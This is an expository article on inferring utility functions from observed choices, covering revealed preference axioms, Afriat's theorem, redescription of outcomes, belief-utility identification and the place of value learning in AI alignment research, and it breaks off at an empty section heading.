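# Recovering a Utility Function from Observed Behaviour

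## The task of inferring a utility function from choices

Recovering a utility function from observed behaviour means working backwards from an agent's choices to a rule that gives higher numbers to the options the agent prefers. The agent may be a shopper, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Economists have worked on the problem since the 1930s. They use revealed preference theory to work out what purchases imply about a buyer's preferences, and choice modelling to fit statistical models to choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Machine learning researchers work on inverse reinforcement learning, a version of the problem for behaviour that unfolds over time.

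Suppose a shopper buys only bread and cheese, and an observer has two of her receipts. In the first week, a loaf cost £2 and a portion of cheese £4, and she spent £24 on 6 loaves and 3 portions. In the second week, a loaf cost £3 and a portion of cheese £2, and she spent £24 on 4 loaves and 6 portions. The observer tries scoring each basket by multiplying the number of loaves by the number of portions. The first basket scores 18 and the second 24. In each week, no basket she could have bought for £24 scores higher than the one she chose.

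The observer can use the rule to predict her choices. If both goods cost £2 next week and she again has £24, her best basket is 6 loaves and 6 portions. The observer can also judge outcomes that never came up. A gift hamper of 5 loaves and 5 portions scores 25, so she should like it slightly better than her second basket. The receipts alone can't settle that comparison, because the hamper would have cost £30 in the first week and £25 in the second, more than she spent in either. Finally, the observer can choose for her. A delivery service with £48 to spend, when bread costs £4 and cheese £3, should order 6 loaves and 8 portions.

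All of this depends on having the right rule, and two receipts are little evidence for one. A different rule fits them equally well but gives a different prediction for next week. It scores each basket by the smaller of two sums, 2 × loaves + 4 × portions and 3 × loaves + 2 × portions. Both of her baskets score 24, and again nothing she could have afforded scores more, though some baskets tie. But with both goods at £2 and £24 to spend, the best basket under this rule is 8 loaves and 4 portions, which scores 32, compared with 30 for 6 and 6.

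### Preferences, utilities and menus

A preference relation records which options an agent ranks at least as high as which others. For example, an agent might rank rye bread above white, white above bagels, and rye above bagels. A utility function assigns numbers that match this ranking, say 3 for rye, 2 for white and 1 for bagels. This is easy for a finite list of options if the ranking covers every pair and contains no cycles. Each option's number can be the count of options, itself included, that the agent ranks no higher than it. If the agent prefers rye to white, white to bagels and bagels to rye, no numbers can match the ranking, because rye's number would have to be larger than itself.

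In an ordinal utility function, only the order of the numbers matters, so 100, 2 and 1 express the same ranking of three breads as 3, 2 and 1. In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the gaps matter too, and only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, an ordinal function is enough when agents choose between goods without uncertainty, but when there is uncertainty, the observer also has to look at choices between gambles. Suppose an agent prefers a bicycle to a radio and a radio to an umbrella, and we set the umbrella's utility at 0 and the bicycle's at 1. If she is indifferent between getting the radio for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the bicycle and a 20% chance of the umbrella, then the radio's utility is 0.8, which the observer could not have learned from her choices between the three objects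 alone.

A menu is the set of options available to the agent when it makes a choice. The shopper's menu in the first week was every basket that cost £24 or less at that week's prices. A choice is informative only when compared with the options the agent passed up. For example, someone who takes a bagel from a shelf with nothing else on it reveals very little about how much they like bagels. A utility function rationalises a set of choices if every chosen option has the highest utility on its menu, or ties for it. Both bread-and-cheese rules rationalise both receipts.

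A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one value for it. Unlimited choices between pairs of breads identify the ranking but not the gaps between the numbers. If the agent chooses by expected utility, choices between gambles identify the gaps too, once the zero and the unit are fixed. Real data are finite, though. *Recovering Utility* (2023) shows that even when only one utility function represents the agent's full preferences, an observer can fit larger and larger finite sets of choices with a sequence of functions that never converges to the true one. The paper's positive results assume that the observer knows some direction in which things objectively improve for the agent, as when more of a good is always better.

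Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. Compression means replacing a record of choices with a shorter description that reproduces them, exactly or nearly. If someone chooses between every possible pair of ten cheeses, a plain record of the 45 answers takes 45 bits. If the answers follow a ranking, the observer can record the ranking instead, which takes only 22 bits because ten cheeses have 3,628,800 possible orders. An answer that contradicts the ranking takes about 6 more bits, to identify which of the 45 pairs it was, and the description is still much shorter than the record. If the person always prefers the older cheese, and the ages are printed on the labels, the description may be even shorter.

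### From eliminating utility to recovering it

By the 1930s ordinal utility theory had become the main framework for describing consumers, but critics often complained that nobody could measure utility. Paul Samuelson, who began revealed preference theory, responded with a 1938 paper aimed at "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" from economics, as Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. He proposed to put conditions on observable purchases and derive from them what ordinal utility theory implied about demand. His condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a buyer who takes basket A when she could have afforded a different basket B must not, on another day, take B when she could have afforded A.

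The weak axiom yields almost all of what ordinal utility theory implies about demand, but with three or more goods it does not guarantee a symmetry between them. Under ordinal utility theory, if a buyer is compensated for the loss of purchasing power, a small rise in the price of bread changes her demand for cheese by as much as the same rise in the price of cheese changes her demand for bread. In 1938 Samuelson wrote that he could not see the gap as an important problem. Hendrik Houthakker closed it in 1950 with a stronger axiom that has the same implications for demand as ordinal utility theory. Samuelson then declared that he had always wanted a theory with the same empirical content as utility theory but better grounded in what people can observe.

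The equivalence also meant that any buyer who met the conditions behaved as if she had a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite set of purchases. Beck remarks that a programme intended to remove utility from economics ended up supplying the tools for deriving it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes how researchers have since applied those tools to other subjects, including language models.

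Economists now use the tools to do something close to what the observer did with the receipts. Beck takes the clearest statement of this method from Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2008). Economists see an agent's choices from some menus and want to know what the agent would choose from others. They write down a family of utility functions with adjustable parameters, estimate the parameters from the menus they have seen, and then find the option with the highest utility on each menu they have not. In the bread-and-cheese case, the family might be loaves to the power *a* times portions to the power 1 − *a*. A shopper with such a utility function spends a share *a* of her money on bread. The receipts show that she spent £12 out of £24 on bread both times, so *a* is one half, and that function ranks baskets exactly as the multiplication rule does. This result depends mostly on the choice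 of family, which excluded the rule with the two sums before the observer had looked at any prices.

### Value learning

AI researchers came to the problem because they wanted machines to have goals that people would endorse, and nobody knew how to write those goals down. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes the goals of a future advanced AI as a utility function over states of affairs, and raises the difficulty of specifying one. *So You Want to Save the World*, an early list of open problems that now opens with a warning that it is very out of date, explains why learning the function seemed a way around this difficulty. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns to maximise a reward signal, has reward as its goal, which is not what people want for themselves. The list therefore calls for "value learners", Daniel Dewey's 2011 term for agents that must learn the utility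 function they are to maximise because they don't know it at the start. Taylor et al. (2016), surveying research areas in alignment, still named specifying the right objective function as one of two major technical obstacles.

More ordinary software has the same need on a smaller scale. Brafman and Domshlak's tutorial on handling preferences gives the example of a shopping site that tries to find the right product for its user. Viappiani, in *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation*, mentions recommender systems, medical decision support and robotics. He writes that agents that decide on people's behalf need formal tools to model preferences, elicit them from the user, and represent them compactly.

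Going from shopping sites to human values in general is a large step. *So You Want to Save the World* argues that humans do not seem to have coherent utility functions. It cites the neurobiology of choice and experiments in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found people violating the axioms of utility theory. It adds that economists and computer scientists had extracted utility functions only for a narrow range of preferences, such as those a single decision support system needs.

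### The claim that compression is the hard part

In a talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), listed a version of this problem as an open one. He asked how to infer a utility function from a detailed and psychologically realistic model of how a human decides. *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* includes nearly the same item in the institute's agenda.

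On the discussion site LessWrong, in the thread *official videos from the singularity summit*, one commenter answered that a research area already dealt with this, namely revealed preference theory. The commenter called obtaining some kind of utility function from observations "rather trivial" and went on: "the key problem is compressing the results". Nor did the commenter think compression a special difficulty of learning values. Anyone building machine intelligence needs general-purpose compression anyway. Without it the whole project gets nowhere, and with it people can probably compress utility functions as well. Another commenter agreed and added two more fields to the list, choice modelling in economics and preference extraction in AI and decision support. (Preference extraction goes by several names. A LessWrong page on *the latest in preference elicitation and preference learning*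 treats extraction, elicitation and learning as one subject, and credits economists with most of the work.)

The commenter's answer changes the question slightly. Yudkowsky had asked about starting from a model of the decision process, which would include whatever goes on in a person's head before the choice. The commenter started from observations, and revealed preference theory uses only the choices themselves. An observer with the fuller model might be able to tell a mistake from a preference when an observer who saw only the choices could not.

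Sotala (2010) had agreed on the same site, before the commenter, that some function would always be available. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, he accepted that one could in principle model a person's preferences with an "insanely complex utility function", but pointed out that there are infinitely many ways of doing so. This made him less optimistic than the commenter, and he turned to decision field theory, a psychological model, as a more realistic description of how people choose.

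The dispute conflates separate questions, one of which is whether any utility function fits the recorded purchases. If every function is allowed, the answer is always yes, because a function that gives every basket the same number makes every choice tie for best. If the observer allows only certain functions, such as those on which more food is always better, some records fit none of them. Afriat's theorem gives the exact condition under which a finite set of purchases fits such a function.

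Another question is which of the functions that fit is the agent's own. The multiplication rule and the rule with the two sums both fit, but at most one of them can correctly predict next week's choices. More receipts would help decide between those two, but they would not help in every case. Beck borrows the example of Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi has fitted the choice perfectly but will probably be wrong about what Sam does next. Some economists and philosophers hold that preferences are simply patterns in choice, so a function that matched everything the agent would choose, from any menu, would leave nothing further to find. Beck argues against them, partly because of cases like Sam's and partly because economists cite preferences as causes of choices, and a choice cannot cause itself.

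This leaves the commenter's own question, whether the observer can state the function briefly enough to predict new choices. A function that gives 1 to each basket on the shopper's receipts and 0 to every other basket rationalises the receipts. It would still do so however many receipts she added, but it would need another entry for each new basket. If both goods now cost £2 and she has £24, the only baskets that score 1 are the two she has bought before, so the observer has to predict that she will buy one of them again and leave £4 or £6 unspent.

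## Choosing the options over which utility is defined

Before fitting a utility function, an observer has to decide what the options were, which of them were available to the agent, what the agent believed about them, and when two options count as the same. These decisions are easy to overlook because the data often seem to settle them. For example, a receipt lists loaves and portions of cheese, so the observer takes baskets as the options and assumes that 6 loaves and 3 portions are the same basket in any week. If the observer can make these decisions however they like, any behaviour will fit some utility function.

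### A function that copies the behaviour

The function that gives 1 to the baskets on the shopper's receipts and 0 to every other basket can be adapted to any behaviour. If each action in each situation counts as a separate option, a function can give 1 to whatever the agent does there and 0 to everything else, so that the agent always takes the single best option. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which maximises a function that returns 1 for whatever it does. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may get more utility from an apple than from an orange, but a function that gives 1 to buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges fits her purchases just as well. Her purchases can't rule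 out that function without some limit on which functions are allowed.

Such a function only copies the behaviour, because the observer has to know what the agent does in a situation before assigning utilities for that situation.

Whether a utility function rules out any behaviour depends on how the observer defines the options. With an apple, an orange and a pear, four menus offer a real choice: the three pairs and the full set. An agent can pick one fruit from each menu in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. If each fruit has the same utility on every menu, and no two fruits tie, there are six possible rankings, so only 6 of the 24 patterns fit. Any of the other 18 would show that this description is wrong. If the observer instead gives each fruit a separate utility on each menu, there are nine numbers to set and all 24 patterns fit. With four fruits, the rankings allow only 24 of 20,736 patterns.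 The ban on ties is also needed, because equal utilities for all the fruits would fit every pattern. For purchases, the assumption that more food is always better rules out the same trivial fit.

Restricting the options too tightly can leave out some of what a person wants. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, a utility function over long sequences of events can capture a desire to keep a promise, which a score added up step by step can't easily do. An observer who looked only at the goods a person ended up with would misunderstand someone who gave up a good meal to keep an appointment. However, with a richer set of options, more functions fit the same choices.

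### What the agent gave up

A purchase does not show what the buyer passed up. Someone who leaves a shop with an orange may have preferred it to an apple. But the apples may have sold out, she may not have noticed them, or she may have been choosing between buying the orange and keeping her bus fare. The alternatives she ranked below the orange are different in each case.

Economists usually assume that the bread-and-cheese shopper could have bought any basket within her budget. In the first week she took 6 loaves and 3 portions of cheese, although 4 of each would have cost the same. Under this assumption, her choice counts against a rule such as loaves × portions × portions, which gives 54 to the basket she took and 64 to the one she left. But if the shop had only three portions of cheese that day, her basket was the best available under this rule too, and the observer could not learn of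 the shortage from the receipt.

### The same fruit on different days

A common objection to utility functions is that what people want varies. Someone might choose an apple on Monday and an orange on Tuesday because that is what she feels like eating, with both fruits available each day. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, and no utility function over fruits fits them unless it gives both fruits equal utility. The usual reply is that the observer described the options badly. An apple on Monday is a different option from an apple on Tuesday, so she can consistently prefer the apple on Monday and the orange on Tuesday.

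The trouble is that the reply would have worked whatever she ate. Over 14 days there are 16,384 possible sequences of apples and oranges, and each one fits some utility function over dated fruit. Other redescriptions rule out most sequences. Suppose the observer guesses that she cares only about whether today's fruit is the same as yesterday's. Then she either switches every day or never switches, so only 4 of the 16,384 sequences fit. If she has an apple on Monday and oranges on Tuesday and Wednesday, the guess was wrong.

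Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote Amos Tversky's 1975 complaint that, without constraints on redescription, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Filipović recounts in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that the philosopher John Broome raised the same worry. Broome proposed treating outcomes as distinct only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier proposed treating them as distinct only when the agent actually prefers one. Baccelli and Mongin think Dreier's rule is better, but doubt that anyone can check it except in simple cases, where one can just ask the agent. The rule is also nearly circular for an observer who sees only choices, because applying it requires knowing the preferences the observer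 is trying to find.

The problem is clearer with gambles. Maurice Allais described a person who makes two choices, with prizes in millions of francs. She first takes 100 for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing. She then takes a 10% chance of 500 over an 11% chance of 100. If she maximises expected utility, and the utility of nothing is 0 and that of 500 is 1, her first choice implies that the utility of 100 is above 10/11, while her second implies that it is below 10/11.

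The observer can repair this by counting "nothing, after turning down a certain 100" as a separate and worse outcome, because she would regret it. If that outcome has utility −0.2 and 100 has utility 0.9, the first choice is 0.9 against 0.899 and the second is 0.1 against 0.099, so both fit. Baccelli and Mongin object that the repair is incomplete, because a person prone to regret would also be annoyed at having taken the 100 when the gamble would have paid 500. Whether the choices still fit then depends on the relative size of the two regrets. Schwarz replies that he would keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function, though he grants that for some purposes it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule. An observer has to pick one approach and keep to it, because a utility for 100 million francs estimated under one rule may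 predict the wrong choices under another.

### When the menu changes the meaning of an option

In the examples so far, the observer could look for inconsistency in the choices themselves. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or norms. In one of his cases, a dinner guest politely takes nothing when the fruit basket holds a single apple, but takes one when it holds two. If the options are described as "nothing", "this apple" and "that apple", she has reversed her choice because of an apple she didn't take, but there is nothing odd about her behaviour.

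Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, answer Sen by adding the norm to the data. The observer lists which options the norm forbids on each menu and compares each chosen option only with the permitted ones. The axioms of revealed preference, adjusted for the norm, still separate choices that fit a preference relation from choices that don't. With one apple in the basket, the only permitted option is to take nothing, so the guest's restraint reveals no dislike of apples. Baccelli and Mongin credit this approach with giving the redescription a proper theory, but they note that the guest passes the adjusted test only because it no longer applies to her pair of choices. The observer must also learn the norm from something other than the choices. An observer who infers it from them can declare every option the agent passed up forbidden, and any behaviour will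 fit again.

In another of Sen's cases the menu carries information. An acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she prefers going to staying at home. Then the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and she stays at home. Bossert and Suzumura explain this by separating what she chooses from what she cares about. "Tea" is an item on the menu, but the outcomes that matter to her are tea in a house without drugs and tea in a house with them. Give the first a utility of 10, staying at home 6, and the second 2. If she starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the acquaintance keeps cocaine, tea is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and she goes. The offer of cocaine removes the doubt, tea is now worth 2, and she stays at home. Her utilities never changed. (Menus also shift choices in ways that neither manners nor information explains, and statistical models of choice have to allow for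 that.)

### Beliefs and utilities

The tea example worked because it stated her beliefs. An observer who sees only the choice has to infer beliefs and utilities together, and different combinations of the two can explain the same choice. Like Sam with the wasabi, someone who drinks poison believing it is gin does not prefer poison. Suppose gin has utility 1 and leaving the glass alone has utility 0. If poison has utility −1,000, she drinks only if she is more than 99.9% sure that the glass holds gin. If poison has utility −1, being 51% sure is enough. If she likes poison as much as gin, she drinks whatever she believes. Seeing her drink once is consistent with all three cases. Mistakes create the same ambiguity, because an agent that always picks the worst option under one utility function behaves exactly like one that always picks the best under its negative.

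Observing more choices helps show what she wanted. If she reads the label and puts the glass down, she probably didn't want poison. The statistician Leonard Savage worked out a general method in the 1950s. His agent chooses between acts, each of which specifies an outcome for every possible state of the world, such as £10 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* summarises the standard result that, if her preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, her decisions can be described as if she gave probabilities to the states and utilities to the outcomes and maximised expected utility. The probabilities come from bets, and Mongin (2018) notes that Savage's concept of subjective probability, like Frank Ramsey's before it, refers back to betting.

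Suppose she is indifferent between getting £10 if it rains and getting £10 if someone draws a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. The observer concludes that she thinks rain is 30% likely. After inferring her probabilities this way, the observer can use gambles to measure her utilities, as with the bicycle, the radio and the umbrella.

The conclusion about rain assumes that £10 is worth as much to her in the rain as in the dry. If she needs a taxi home when it rains, money may be worth twice as much to her then. In that case, if *p* is her probability of rain, the bet on rain is worth 2*p* and the bet on the urn is worth 0.3 × (2*p* + 1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 3/17, or about 18%. Every other bet she makes on the weather will also fit both accounts, because the observer can always lower the probability of a state and raise the utilities in it to compensate.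 Even with unlimited bets, the observer cannot identify her probability of rain without assuming that the state makes no difference to the utility of an outcome. Savage's method gives a single answer because it makes that assumption, but her bets satisfy his axioms on either account, so the observer cannot tell from them whether the assumption is false.

Redescribing the outcome as "£10 when she needs a taxi" does not help much here. Savage's method requires acts that give the same outcome in every state, and no act can give her that outcome in states where she doesn't need a taxi.

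An observer who only wants to predict her bets can ignore all this, but it matters to someone who acts for her with a better forecast. Suppose the chance of rain is really 50%. A helper who thinks money matters equally to her in all weathers will value £10 if it rains the same as £10 if it stays dry, while a helper who knows about the taxi will value £10 if it rains twice as much.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

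*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) showed that a decision-maker's uncertainty can make their utility function easier to infer, even though the observer must also infer their beliefs. If a traveller tests negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test, no official would quarantine him, so the decision reveals nothing about how an official weighs liberty against public health. If he has some symptoms and no test result, officials with different priorities will decide differently.

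Their main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let *c* be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − *c* the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is *q*, treating has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*c* and not treating has an expected cost of *q*(1 − *c*). Treating is at least as good whenever *q* is at least *c*, so the doctor's threshold for treatment shows how she weighs the two errors. If she treats every patient at 12% and above and nobody at 9% or below, *c* lies between 0.09 and 0.12, and she thinks a missed heart attack is roughly seven to ten times as bad as a needless treatment.

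To find the threshold, the observer needs patients close to it on both sides. Laidlaw and Russell prove that log(2/*δ*)/(*p*ε) decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within ε with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *p* is roughly how densely the patients' probabilities cluster around *c*. To be 95% sure of *c* to within 0.02, the observer needs 185 decisions if *p* is 1, and 1,845 if *p* is 0.1. If every case is clear-cut, *p* is 0 and no amount of data is enough. The observer therefore learns little from a doctor who is unsure about many patients but never near her threshold.

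The doctor need not be perfect. She might, for example, consider only rules that use blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which measurements she uses, the same number of decisions is enough under a mild technical condition. If the observer must work out which ones she uses, the proof needs a further smoothness condition, and the number of decisions grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. But if the observer knows only that her decisions are close to the best possible, even unlimited data will not identify *c*.

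The observer can also let *c* differ between groups of patients, such as those with and without insurance, and check whether the doctor applies the same threshold to both. This describes the outcomes more finely, but the doctor's choices could still contradict it, because each threshold covers many patients. The observer needs enough cases near the threshold in each group to estimate it.

The result has demanding assumptions. There are only two actions, the right decision always costs less than the wrong one, and the doctor minimises expected cost, so she doesn't distort probabilities as psychologists have found people do. The observer and the doctor must also know how likely a heart attack is given each patient's record. Laidlaw and Russell accept that this is rarely true in practice, and suggest that the observer estimate the probabilities from data. That would give the observer the correct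 probabilities, which may not be the ones the doctor believes. Suppose she overestimates every risk by a factor of two and treats anyone she thinks has at least a 20% chance of a heart attack. The observer sees her treat everyone whose actual chance is at least 10%, and concludes that she thinks a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, when she thinks it is only four times as bad.

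## Testing choices for consistency and building a utility function that fits

Once an observer has decided what the options were and which were available, they can check whether any sensible utility function fits the choices. Economists have worked out the method most fully for purchases, where the available options are all the baskets the shopper can afford. The observer assumes that more is better, but does not have to guess a formula for the utility function.

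A pair of numbers can stand for a basket, so (4, 2) means 4 loaves of bread and 2 portions of cheese. Prices of (2, 1) mean £2 a loaf and £1 a portion.

### The weak, strong and generalised axioms

A basket that the shopper buys is directly revealed preferred to any other basket that would have cost no more at that day's prices. She could have bought the other basket, so if she maximises utility, it can't be better than the one she chose. If the other basket would have cost less, hers is strictly revealed preferred to it. She could have bought the cheaper basket and spent the change on a little more of everything. That larger basket would have been better than the cheaper one but no better than the one she chose, so the one she chose is better than the cheaper one.

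Under Samuelson's weak axiom, two different baskets can't each be directly revealed preferred to the other. Suppose a consumer buys (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2). Each purchase costs £10, and the other basket would have cost £8 at the same prices, so each basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates the axiom.

No utility function that increases with both goods can fit both purchases. At prices (2, 1) she bought (4, 2), but she could have bought (2, 4) and spent the remaining £2 on two more portions of cheese. So (4, 2) must be at least as good as (2, 6), which is better than (2, 4). At prices (1, 2) she bought (2, 4), but she could have bought (4, 2) and two more loaves. So (2, 4) must be at least as good as (6, 2), which is better than (4, 2). The contradiction doesn't show what went wrong. She may have changed her mind between the two days,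 or the observer may have the menus wrong because the shop was short of cheese on one day and bread on the other.

Some contradictions appear only when the observer looks at more than two purchases. Suppose the shop also sells olives, and she buys one item a week:

| Week | Loaf of bread | Portion of cheese | Jar of olives | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £1 | £3 | bread |
| 2 | £3 | £2 | £1 | cheese |
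| 3 | £1 | £3 | £2 | olives |

No two of these purchases violate the weak axiom. For example, she could have afforded cheese when she bought bread, but bread was too expensive when she bought cheese. Together, though, the purchases reveal that she prefers bread to cheese, cheese to olives and olives to bread, and no utility function can match such a cycle. Houthakker's strong axiom rules out cycles of any length.

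The strong axiom also forbids some behaviour that a utility function can explain. At prices (1, 1), with £6 to spend, she might buy (2, 4) one week and (4, 2) the next. Each basket is directly revealed preferred to the other, which violates both the weak and the strong axiom, but she may like the two equally. The function a + b, where a is the number of loaves and b the number of portions, fits both purchases. The generalised axiom, GARP, allows cycles in which every basket would have cost exactly what she spent, and forbids only those in which at least one would have cost less. Afriat called this condition "cyclical consistency", according to *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003). Hal Varian later introduced the present name.

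The strong axiom is still the right test for an observer who believes that the shopper has a single best basket for every combination of prices and budget. With only two goods, an observer testing GARP can ignore cycles of more than two purchases, because a set of purchases violates GARP only if some pair of purchases in it does. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) cite proofs of this result in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

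### Running the test

Checking every possible cycle soon becomes impractical, because even ten purchases can form 1,112,073 of them. Varian's algorithm avoids this:

1. For each pair of purchases i and j, work out what basket j would have cost at the prices of purchase i. If it would have cost no more than basket i, mark i as preferred to j in a table.
2. Close the table under transitivity. Whenever i is marked as preferred to k, and k as preferred to j, mark i as preferred to j as well. Taking each purchase in turn as k is enough to find every chain.
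3. For every pair in which i is marked as preferred to j, check whether basket i would have cost less than basket j at the prices of purchase j. If it would have, the purchases violate GARP.

In the example with olives, step 1 marks bread as preferred to cheese, cheese to olives and olives to bread. Step 2 adds that bread is preferred to olives, by way of cheese. In step 3 the observer finds the violation in week 3, when the buyer paid £2 for olives although a loaf cost only £1. The number of checks grows with the cube of the number of purchases, so ten purchases need about a thousand checks.

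The algorithm assumes that she could have spent her change on something, which may be false if goods come only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys one loaf at prices (3, 2) and one portion of cheese at prices (2, 3). Each time the other item was £1 cheaper, so the purchases violate GARP. But £3 could never have bought more than one item, so a + b fits. They credit Matthew Polisson and John Quah with showing that the problem disappears if she can also spend money on something divisible, even if the observer never sees her buy it. (The shopper who bought (4, 2) and (2, 4) has no such excuse, because her £2 of change would have bought two whole items.)

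Purchases fail the test if they contain one violation, however small the amount of money involved, so Afriat also proposed an efficiency index to measure how close they come to satisfying GARP.

### Afriat's theorem

If the purchases pass, a utility function that fits them exists, and the observer can write it down. Let xᵢ be the basket she bought on occasion i and pᵢ the prices, so that pᵢ·x is what a basket x would have cost at those prices. Afriat's theorem says that for a finite set of purchases the following statements are equivalent:

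- Some utility function fits the purchases and has no local peaks or plateaus, meaning that near every basket there is another she likes better.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each for every purchase, such that uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) for all i and j.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the purchases.

In the inequalities, uᵢ is the utility of basket i. Lahaie, in *Kernel Methods for Revealed Preference Analysis*, interprets λᵢ as the marginal utility of wealth, roughly what one more pound was worth to her on that occasion. The term pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) is how much more basket j would have cost than basket i. If basket j would have cost £2 more and an extra pound was worth 3 units of utility, basket j can be at most 6 units better than the one she bought.

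The λs have to differ when a pound is worth more to her on some occasions than on others. Suppose she buys basket 1 in a week when she has plenty of money, although basket 2 would have cost £5 less. In a lean week she buys basket 2, and basket 1 would have cost £1 more. If both λs were 1, u₁ would have to be at least 5 above u₂ but no more than 1 above it. If the λ for the lean week is 5 and the other stays at 1, u₁ = 5 and u₂ = 0 satisfy both inequalities.

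Given numbers that satisfy the inequalities, Afriat's utility function is

U(x) = minimum over i of uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ).

This function fits any purchase j. At basket j, term j equals uⱼ and, by the inequalities, every other term is at least uⱼ, so U(xⱼ) = uⱼ. Any other basket she could have afforded would have cost no more than basket j, so term j is at most uⱼ there. U is the minimum of the terms, so it can't be larger than term j, and no affordable basket has a higher utility than the one she bought.

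The harder part is to show that GARP guarantees suitable numbers. Fostel and colleagues start with the case where, at each purchase, no other basket would have cost exactly the same as the one she bought. There must then be at least one purchase at which every other basket was too expensive. Otherwise the observer could go from any purchase to another whose basket would have cost less at the first purchase's prices. Repeating this step would eventually lead back to a purchase already visited, completing a cycle that GARP forbids.

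The observer sets that purchase aside and finds numbers for the others. They then give it a u low enough to satisfy the upper limits that the others place on it. Its u may now be far below theirs, so they raise its λ until the upper limits it places on the others are at least as high as the utilities they already have. Raising λ always works, because every other basket cost more at the prices of the purchase set aside. The observer finds numbers for the others by repeating this procedure on smaller and smaller sets until one purchase is left, for which any numbers will do.

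Ties complicate the proof because raising λ has no effect on the inequality for a basket that would have cost exactly the same as the one bought. Fostel and colleagues handle ties by tightening the limits on the tied baskets before finding their numbers, then giving the last purchase the highest u allowed. The number of steps in the full procedure grows with the cube of the number of purchases. An observer can instead give the inequalities to any linear programming solver.

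### Why purchases can't test concavity

By Afriat's theorem, if any increasing utility function fits a finite set of purchases, a concave one fits too. Under a concave function, a basket halfway between two others has at least the average of their utilities, which is how economists usually express a taste for variety. Surprisingly, then, even someone who dislikes variety can't disprove concave utility through her purchases. *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, by Polisson and Renou, gives a simple proof of the theorem meant to explain why.

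Suppose a consumer's utility from amounts a and b of two goods is a² + b². She would rather have a lot of one good than some of each, so she always spends all her money on whichever is cheaper. An observer who thinks her utility function is a + b, which is concave, also expects her to buy only the cheaper good. When the prices are equal, all baskets that use up her money have the same utility under a + b, so that function fits whatever she buys. No number of purchases can therefore distinguish the two functions. A direct choice between (5, 5) and (8, 0) would distinguish them, because (5, 5) has the higher utility under a + b (10 against 8) but the lower utility under a² + b² (50 against 64).

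When each unit of a good has the same price, the edge of the shopper's budget is a straight line. If her utility function has a dent, meaning a region where mixtures are worse than the baskets at either side, she can always do better than a basket in the dent by moving along the line to one side. As Lahaie explains, the shopper never buys the baskets in the dent, so the observer can't learn how deep it is.

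The observer also sees only the basket she took, not the others she would have liked equally. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, attribute the result to this limit. If she named every basket that tied for best at equal prices, she would name (6, 0) and (0, 6) but not (3, 3), and the observer could reject a + b.

Prices that change with quantity make concavity testable, because a curved budget can touch the utility function where the function isn't concave. GARP still works with such prices, but Afriat's function becomes less reliable because each of its terms copies the price schedule of one purchase. If a shop halves the price of bread after the tenth loaf, the function may bend at ten loaves, even though the discount has nothing to do with how much the shopper likes bread. Lahaie warns that the utilities the function assigns to new baskets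 can then be arbitrarily far from the true ones.

Other assumptions are testable even when prices are fixed. Suppose she buys (3, 3) both at prices (2, 1) and at prices (1, 2). If her utility function is smooth, the rate at which she would swap bread for cheese at her best basket must equal the price ratio. A loaf would then have to be worth both two portions of cheese and half a portion at the same basket. So no smooth increasing function fits, but min(a, b), which has a kink at (3, 3), does.

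An observer can also make the test stricter by assuming more about which options are better. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a case that amounts to betting on a fair coin. A ticket that pays out on heads costs £2, and one that pays the same amount on tails costs £1. A buyer spends £2 on one heads ticket, when she could have bought two tails tickets and had the same chance of winning twice as much. A single purchase can't violate GARP, but this one violates a version of the axiom in which a larger prize at the same odds is strictly better.

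### Fitting the same purchases with different functions

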